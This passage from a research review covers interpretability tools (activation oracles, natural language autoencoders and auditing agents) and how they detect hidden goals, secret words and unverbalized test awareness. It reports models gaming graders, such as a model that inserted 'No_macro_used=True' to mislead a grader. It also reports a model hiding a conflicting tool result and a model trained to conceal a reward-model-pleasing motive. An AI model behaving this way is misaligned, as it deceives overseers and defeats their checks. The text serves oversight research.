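Suppose an oracle receives the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt and answers "Texas". It may have read "Texas" from the vector, which would reveal a step in the model's reasoning. It may instead have recovered "Dallas" from the vector and worked out the state itself. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes the oracle no more useful than a person who reads the prompt. Or the oracle may have guessed, since Texas is a common answer to questions about American states.

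Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a general version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second network, the reporter, answers questions using the AI's internal state. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. It might become a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, or a simulator of a human, which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers on the training cases. But if a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the simulator would say the diamond is still there, even if the AI knows it is gone.

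Training an oracle leaves the same ambiguity, because someone who had only the text could also tell whether a review is positive or guess which words came next. An oracle can therefore do very well in training by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as a sensible reader would. To distinguish such an oracle from one that reports what the model itself computed, researchers need questions on which the two would give different answers.

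Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that on some earlier tests, a model without access to activations can do as well as methods that use them. They used six sets of questions from the evaluations of Patchscopes and LatentQA, such as which currency a country uses. Given only the original text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average, the same as LatentQA and far more than Patchscopes (38%). With Ministral-8B, text alone scored 68% and LatentQA 61%.

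Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input text from activations, and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary language model that never saw the activations. This did about as well as LatentQA on most of the six sets, so recovering the input text would be enough to explain those results. They also set up cases where the translator had knowledge that the target model lacked. The translator tended to answer from its own knowledge, even though its answers were supposed to describe the target model.

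A better test uses facts that are neither in the prompt nor known to the translator. Li and colleagues made up people and fine-tuned a model on their biographies. The prompt contained only a name, and the translator had to find a fact such as the person's favourite food. LatentQA did not do significantly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. These scores are low, but nobody knows how high a perfect translator could score, and ordinary probes scored only 25% on a similar dataset.

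The secret-word game gives stronger evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used prompts that didn't contain the secret and took activations only from the prompt. Without those activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the word in 22 to 43% of cases, so they must have read information from the activations that wasn't in the prompt's text.

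### Ordinary behaviour is harder

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) suggest that planted secrets might be unusually easy to find. When they steered a model slightly towards "pirate", its text still looked normal to another language model, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Fine-tuning a model to hide a word may have a similar effect, so in March 2026 they tested Karvonen and colleagues' released oracles on behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in Qwen3-32B.

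They designed three tests in which reading the nearby text would not help. In one, the oracle had to predict the number the model was about to give as its answer to an arithmetic problem. It gave answers such as "the number 10" whether the correct result was −8,369 or 138.

Another test used pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers inserted the same words into the model's reasoning on both problems. An oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently in the two cases, because only one problem lacked the fact. The tested oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

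For the third test, the researchers found prompts where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer, though its written reasoning never mentioned the user. They measured the oracle's AUC, which is how often it ranked a randomly chosen case of this flattery above a case without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the oracle scored between 0.55 and 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, which is probably too high because Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data.

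About half of 77 of the oracle's answers were also so general that they would fit almost any problem, such as the answer that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers were often confabulations. When the model was counting arrangements of plates, the oracle mentioned the letters of the word "BANANA". On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it described hens laying eggs.

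The results were more mixed when the oracle had to explain why a reasoning model was about to change its mind. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but another language model could have produced half of those from the preceding text alone, which leaves about 5%. When the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed its mind for a different reason, the oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before the point it was reading. It did better when it could choose among four possible reasons, getting 66% right against 47% for a model given only the text, but this test had only 15 questions.

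Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle about events that Chinese models censor, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989. It revealed censored facts at least as readily without activations as with them. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen and had already learned the facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship. Without that comparison, the oracle would have seemed to extract the facts from the activations. In a workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they recommend running an oracle without activations as a standard check.

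### Better data and better measurements

By June 2026, a group that included Karvonen and Nanda had responded to these findings with *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced AObench, a set of 11 tasks based partly on the failures that Jakkli and colleagues had found. One task repeats the test with the same words in different contexts. Others penalise vague answers and confabulation.

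They blamed the vagueness largely on the LatentQA data, since an oracle can seldom find the answers to its questions in the activations and therefore learns to guess. For the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Bauer and colleagues made three other changes, and tested each for its effect on the original recipe, which scored 0.244 on AObench, where chance is 0:

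| Problem | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answers and text inversion | New questions about the model's reasoning | AObench score rises to 0.310 |
| Web text can be predicted without knowing what the model represents | Predict the model's own reasoning instead | AObench score rises to 0.274 |
| One layer may lack the information | Use five neighbouring layers | AObench score rises by about 0.05 |
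| The oracle's own expectations outweigh the activation | Add the activation at twice the strength | Score for avoiding confabulation rises from 79% to 85% |

With all four changes, the AObench score was 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a clear improvement but still low. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), by other researchers, takes the use of more layers further. Its oracle receives activations from every layer of the target model, each at the matching layer of the oracle.

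Bauer and colleagues also argued that some of the earlier results were too pessimistic. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides a useful difference in the probabilities they give to "Yes" and "No". On a task about flattery, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, but its probabilities gave an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, so the tendency to answer "No" would explain their low figure only if they had calculated it from the written answers.

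The amount of input also matters. When the task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when it read the whole text.

On narrow tasks, even the better-trained oracles of Bauer and colleagues repeatedly matched linear probes, the simplest trained tool, but never clearly exceeded them. The researchers also trained a model on the same objective using the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They consider this single run too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would offer little for monitoring, because a system could use the text instead. Oracles could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or help compare two models.

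### Knowing when to trust an answer

An oracle that confabulates would be much safer to use if it gave a warning. Torrielli and colleagues had oracles rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt at the secret word, but the ratings were useless as warnings, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

Asking the same question repeatedly is more informative. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each activation in the secret-word game and kept a word only if at least eight answers agreed on it. This discarded four-fifths of the cases, but accuracy on the rest was 94%, compared with 47% without the filter. An oracle strongly biased toward a wrong answer will still repeat it, so the filter would have accepted "the number 10".

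An auditor who has a list of possible answers can do better still. Torrielli and colleagues calculated the probability that the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and chose the highest. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and at least nine in ten of the more confident half of the answers were right. The oracle often had the information but assigned its probability to words such as "secret" and "password". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar method to check whether a model believes it is being tested. It compares the probabilities of "evaluation" and "deployment", and asks the question with the words in both orders because the oracle may favour the later one. Both methods need a list of possible answers, which an auditor searching for an unknown goal does not have.

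Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, addressed confabulation differently, with a translator that rebuilds the original text from the activation without being given a question. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. Supervised training alone did worse than the best question-trained translators, so they sampled eight reconstructions for each activation and trained the translator to make those that preserved the gist, details, names and numbers more likely.

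They tested the new method on one-sentence summaries of medical notes, a kind of text missing from its training. Question-trained translators, including an activation oracle, invented a patient's name in 87 to 99% of cases, while the new method did so in 10%. It found the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1 to 9% for the others, so its main advantage is that it leaves out what it can't recover. It was better at identifying the intent of harmful requests but worse at recovering patients' sex, where it did no better than a model with no information. More than a quarter of its reconstructions in the main tests were highly repetitive.

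The reconstruction makes errors easier to trace, because a person can see whether it already contained the mistake. But the method is designed for text inversion. It addresses invented details and does not show whether a translator can report something the model has worked out that is not in the text.

### Blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from original models. Bauer and colleagues suggest that future work train an oracle on the fine-tuned model to detect what fine-tuning has changed, but Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that this can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

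An oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the hidden word 94% of the time from models that gave hints about it. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35%. The gaps were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, but oracles trained on a model hiding the same word didn't reliably do better there either. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

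A linear probe on the oracle's internal activations could still identify the word it failed to output, so the information did reach the oracle. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 (of 36) partly restored the answer, so the training had changed how those layers turn the information into words. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word because it influenced every training example but was almost never the right answer. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation, and they studied only one small model.

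Resampling does not protect against this kind of failure, because the oracles were often confident in the wrong word. If a developer's finished model has a hidden goal that affects every activation, training an oracle on that model could teach the oracle to overlook the goal. Comparing the oracle's answers with those of an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model would be a sensible check.

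## Translators trained by reconstruction: natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers can get from the text, such as which words came next. Nobody has known answers for what a model is computing, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, score a description of an activation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. SAEs learn from a similar score, but an NLA passes the activation through English text instead of a list of dictionary entries.

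### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives instructions to describe an activation in four or five short snippets, and the software replaces a placeholder in the prompt with the activation itself. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description but not the original text, and a final learned step turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the activation.

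Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text about it, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and AR(z) is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure as an SAE's explained variance. If the average error is 0.08, and always guessing the mean activation would give an average error of 0.32, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75.

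The two models learn at the same time but in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer samples the words of its text, so the reconstruction error can't flow back through the text to adjust the verbalizer's weights directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely.

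At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, for which they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

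### What keeps the text readable

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "Texas" and "cheese" everywhere in its text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but the text would mislead readers.

In October 2026, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this for every such code. Let σ be any reversible way of rewriting texts. If the verbalizer AV applies σ to its text and the reconstructor AR undoes it, the result is

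(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

which is the original round trip. No FVE, however high, can therefore guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly.

In practice, the warm start keeps the text in English. In early experiments without it, some NLAs wrote garbled text even as their FVE rose. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

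Verbalizers and reconstructors may still develop codes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that they consistently did so in an artificial setting where the true content was known. Denamganaï tested two released NLAs by giving each one's text to the other's reconstructor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was no worse than the NLA's own at telling true statements from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in one of two versions of the test, so its verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions.

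The warm start does less to keep the text true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Denamganaï reports that the normal NLA's statements were also mostly implausible, with the plausible share falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

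### Three cases and how researchers checked them

Because the score can't show whether the text is accurate, the evidence for NLAs depends on checks by other methods. The most practical check began with a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's text mentioned Russian at a point in the user's message before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

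The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The NLA's text named the right language well before the model began to use it, and seldom named any other foreign language. This made them suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The discovery is convincing because anyone can check the examples without trusting the NLA, although only retraining the model without these examples could prove that they caused the problem.

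In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's text, the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that result. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence the output, supported this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone, but the attribution graph doesn't test that conclusion.

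Researchers can also check a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's text already mentions a rabbit at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference, Δ, to steer the model at the line break:

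h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

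The vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. To rule this out, the researchers used a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the two versions. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

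Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) accept that the activation affects the choice but doubt that it should be called a belief, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output, would respond to the steering in the same way. Their narrower interpretation fits the evidence better. The setup is also fragile, and the researchers found it difficult to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

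Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. For example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade them and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

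### Unspoken awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies and generated an NLA description for each. Another language model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, and a single sign was enough to flag the transcript.

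Even rare errors can make this rule flag a noticeable share of transcripts. If the NLA wrongly suggested a test at one token in a thousand, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers therefore needed a comparison with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

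The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers tried to change the belief and checked whether the NLA measurements changed too. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered it. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

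Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. This is a serious alternative explanation for SWE-bench, where some NLA descriptions name the benchmark's format. A model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without that recognition changing its behaviour.

The method also misses cases. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. One reason is that 50 tokens are a tiny part of a long reply, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the open statements often gave no sign that the model was aware of a test. The measurements are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model recognises one. A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was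 a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model might then notice clues it had previously missed, or might answer dishonestly, but they didn't show that NLAs give more accurate results than asking does.

### False details

Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text doesn't mention. NLAs typically confabulate in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the claims in many descriptions and found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They recommend reading NLA descriptions for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

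Reconstruction can succeed despite such errors because a false detail can carry true information. The name of the wrong Korean source still indicates that the activation has to do with Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, on average, and removing a false but related claim worsened it more than removing an irrelevant one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the greater usefulness of true claims might be expected to reduce it.

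Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, obtained worse results with open models. They tested four NLAs from Anthropic's public release and found that the input text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93% of the NLAs' claims. When they trained new NLAs for three models with the same recipe, this share rose as reconstruction improved. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA offered three different wrong names.

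The judge compared claims only with the text, so it could mark a correct statement about something the model had worked out for itself as unsupported. These percentages therefore don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model. Despite their errors, the descriptions were informative. Another model that read only a description picked the real continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

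### Missing information and cost

An NLA describes what one activation contains, but not the algorithm that produced it or how representations combine across layers. In the Dallas example, it might output "Texas" at the last token, but it would not show how attention brought information about Dallas there. Like activation oracles, NLAs don't show which part of the activation led to a given sentence in the description, and they may add inferences that aren't in the activation.

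Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other interpretability methods can detect it. They don't know how often this happens. Until someone finds out, an NLA's failure to mention a problem is weak evidence that the problem is absent.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Sampling 50 positions reduces this to 25,000 but can miss what happens elsewhere. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. NLAs are practical for investigating a few strange transcripts, but unlike probes, they take too much computation to monitor all of a company's traffic.

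### Can a monitor rely on the text?

To be useful for monitoring, an NLA's text should help a reader tell a true account of what happened from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just under 100 real conversations for each. For every conversation, a language model wrote short true statements about things like the topic or the user's requests, then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A second language model read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true statement.

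Some false statements look wrong even without any evidence. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from unrelated conversations and calculated

gain = (score − score with unrelated descriptions) / (1 − score with unrelated descriptions)

The score is the share of false statements that the true one beats. Qwen scored 0.615 with the right descriptions and 0.563 with unrelated ones, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the second model read the conversation itself, the gain was 92 to 100%. The NLA descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation a statement belonged to, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. They conveyed the subject of the conversation but lost most of the details.

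A monitor that can read the conversation doesn't need an NLA to check such details, so Denamganaï also tested something the conversation doesn't reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have chosen the same option anyway. Someone reading the conversation would need a separate run without the hint to tell which had happened. A linear probe on the activation could partly distinguish the two cases, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the NLA descriptions mentioned the hint, and no reader of the descriptions achieved a gain above 8%.

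This result is more damaging than the first because it concerns the kind of hidden influence that would make an NLA worth using. However, it covers only one task and two fairly small models, and each reader saw one description of one activation. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur over many tokens, which might work better. But Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which NLAs and several other tools were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

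### Changes to the recipe

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the squared error, which can fail to reward a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the text correctly describes it as horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the text, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. Writing "horizontal" therefore doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

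An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the verbalizer's description. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor tell which, so the verbalizer now earns a reward for using it. On three models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the text from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

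Bazzani and Mossing kept the squared error and changed the verbalizer's input. Their NLA for Qwen3-8B reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier tokens. A short final stage of training also uses a language model to reward claims it can confirm and penalise false ones. Together, these changes improved results on most of their evaluations. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly because its text became vague.

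Another experiment tested whether NLAs can bring out knowledge that a model has but can't readily report. Qwen3-8B guessed the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, which was the black-box baseline. This improvement is of limited value because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B just by reading the text. NLAs would be more valuable if they could do the same for the most capable models, since no stronger model could read the text instead.

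To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript would need 157 instead of 10,000. Averaging weakens a signal that appears at only one token, such as a secret word. But when a model made up a fact, widening the window made the fabrication easier to detect, until the window extended beyond the invented passage.

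As with SAEs, lower reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful the descriptions are. Results on every evaluation improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model might have solved a maths problem and when a book was written.

Dingeto suggests changing the target model instead. In the artificial setting, training the target model to make chosen information easy to decode led new NLAs to report that information faithfully. However, developers must decide in advance what the model should reveal, and auditors can't use this method on a finished model without altering the model they want to examine.

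### Models that read and write activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see NLAs as an early form of what they call an activation language model, which would translate between activations and ordinary language in both directions. They would train the reading side on many tasks at once, including describing activations, answering questions about them and predicting the results of patching experiments. The writing side would turn a description into a steering vector or a probe. A researcher could then ask which earlier tokens had shaped an activation, or how a proposed steering vector would change the model's behaviour, and get an answer without running the experiment.

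This proposal comes closer to a universal translator than any other so far. Its predictions are also easier to check than descriptions of a model's thoughts, because researchers can run some of the experiments and compare the results. Those comparisons could also serve as training data. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way would give reliable answers about experiments unlike those it was trained on.

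The first evidence that skills transfer between such tasks is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 to answer questions, as an activation oracle does. It did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had the same question training but had not first been trained to read activations. But a copy first trained to reproduce the text before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often did about as well. Rewording a question could also change the scores by around 10%.

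An activation language model would initially work for only one target model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA can also read lightly fine-tuned versions of its target. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, applied an existing NLA to other compatible models by converting those models' activations through a shared space.

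## Language-model agents that choose and combine tools

Translators such as NLAs take a vector as input. Language models can also help with interpretability by reading evidence from other tools, such as the texts that activate a neuron, and choosing what to examine next.

### From describing neurons to searching activations

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) traces this use of language models to a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained neurons. The researchers showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked what the neuron detected. To score the answer, they had a language model use only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

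Suppose a neuron's activations on the tokens "Dallas", "to", "Houston" and "by" are 10, 0, 0 and 0. Given the explanation "cities in Texas", a model might predict 10, 0, 10 and 0, for a correlation of 0.58. Given "the city of Dallas", it would predict the activations perfectly, for a correlation of 1.

An explainer that sees one fixed set of passages can't check its first idea. Later researchers extended this method to millions of SAE entries. SAGE, a 2026 system, instead uses an agent that repeatedly proposes an explanation of an SAE entry and tests it.

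Balasubramanian and Feizi's own system does without a trained dictionary. They ran Gemma-2-9B on about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around its token. Their agent, which uses the small model GPT-4o-mini, receives an activation but not the text that produced it. It retrieves the most similar stored activations, reads their texts and looks for a common theme. It then averages the activations that share the theme, scales the result to length 1 to get a direction u, and removes that direction from the original activation a:

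a′ = a − (a · u) u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (0, 1), then a′ is (3, 0). The agent searches again with a′ to find the next theme. If the first theme still dominates the results, u didn't capture it properly and the agent can try again. The procedure produces a list of directions and a record of every search, so a person can check the answer without trusting the agent.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared the agent with an activation oracle and an SAE that other researchers had already trained:

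| Task | Search agent | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Telling the concept from closely related ones (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the gender a model assumes for its user | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Steering (0 to 2) | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |

The search agent was also better at listing the main concepts in a passage from its average activation. The oracle did better on secret words, but its lead was fairly small given that the search agent ran only one search per answer. These scores are higher than in the oracle's original test partly because related words, such as "fire" for "flame", counted as correct.

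Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that SAEs and oracles act like compressed databases, and that neither has yet produced insights that a search of its training data could not. Their results support this for tasks where the answer is a topic or a word. They don't show that an oracle works by retrieval, and none of the tasks tests what a model has computed over several steps, which the agent's linear tools can't express. The agent's database also has gaps, and the agent did poorly on summaries of laws until the researchers added some legal documents. Adding documents is much easier than retraining an SAE, but someone has to notice that they are missing. Each question also costs more, because the agent calls a language model several times.

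### A hidden motive and several sets of tools

An auditing agent has the broader task of finding out what is wrong with a whole model. It questions the model, picks a tool to examine a suspicious answer, forms a hypothesis, tests it with further questions and writes a report. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can give an agent almost any method as a tool, from probes to model editing, or let it rely on the model's behaviour alone.

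Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such agents in May 2026 to test whether NLAs help with a complete audit. The agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers had first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

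The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target in every condition. The researchers varied whether the agent also had an NLA, an SAE or a tool for searching some or all of the target's training data. They trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that didn't include the invented study. To win, the agent's report had to establish that the target knew of these preferences as a documented fact about reward models, not just that it had odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the model's verdicts on 22 reports matched their own.

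Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents without one found it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the answer. The NLA's text described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases" or something similar. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

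The results depended heavily on which training data the agent could search. When it could search everything, adding an NLA raised the success rate. When it could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents limited to this text even did better than those that could search everything. They tended to search for "reward model" and find the study almost immediately, whereas the others assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

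This gives NLAs an advantage over the other tools in one situation, but even there the agent failed in at least 85% of runs. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The choice of layer made the test easier, because earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor with a new model would not know which layer to use.

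An NLA starts as a copy of its target, so this one's weights already contained what the target had learned about the invented study. Some of its text may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor could still use the text as a lead, but that possibility makes the experiment weaker evidence that NLAs can read a motive from activations.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

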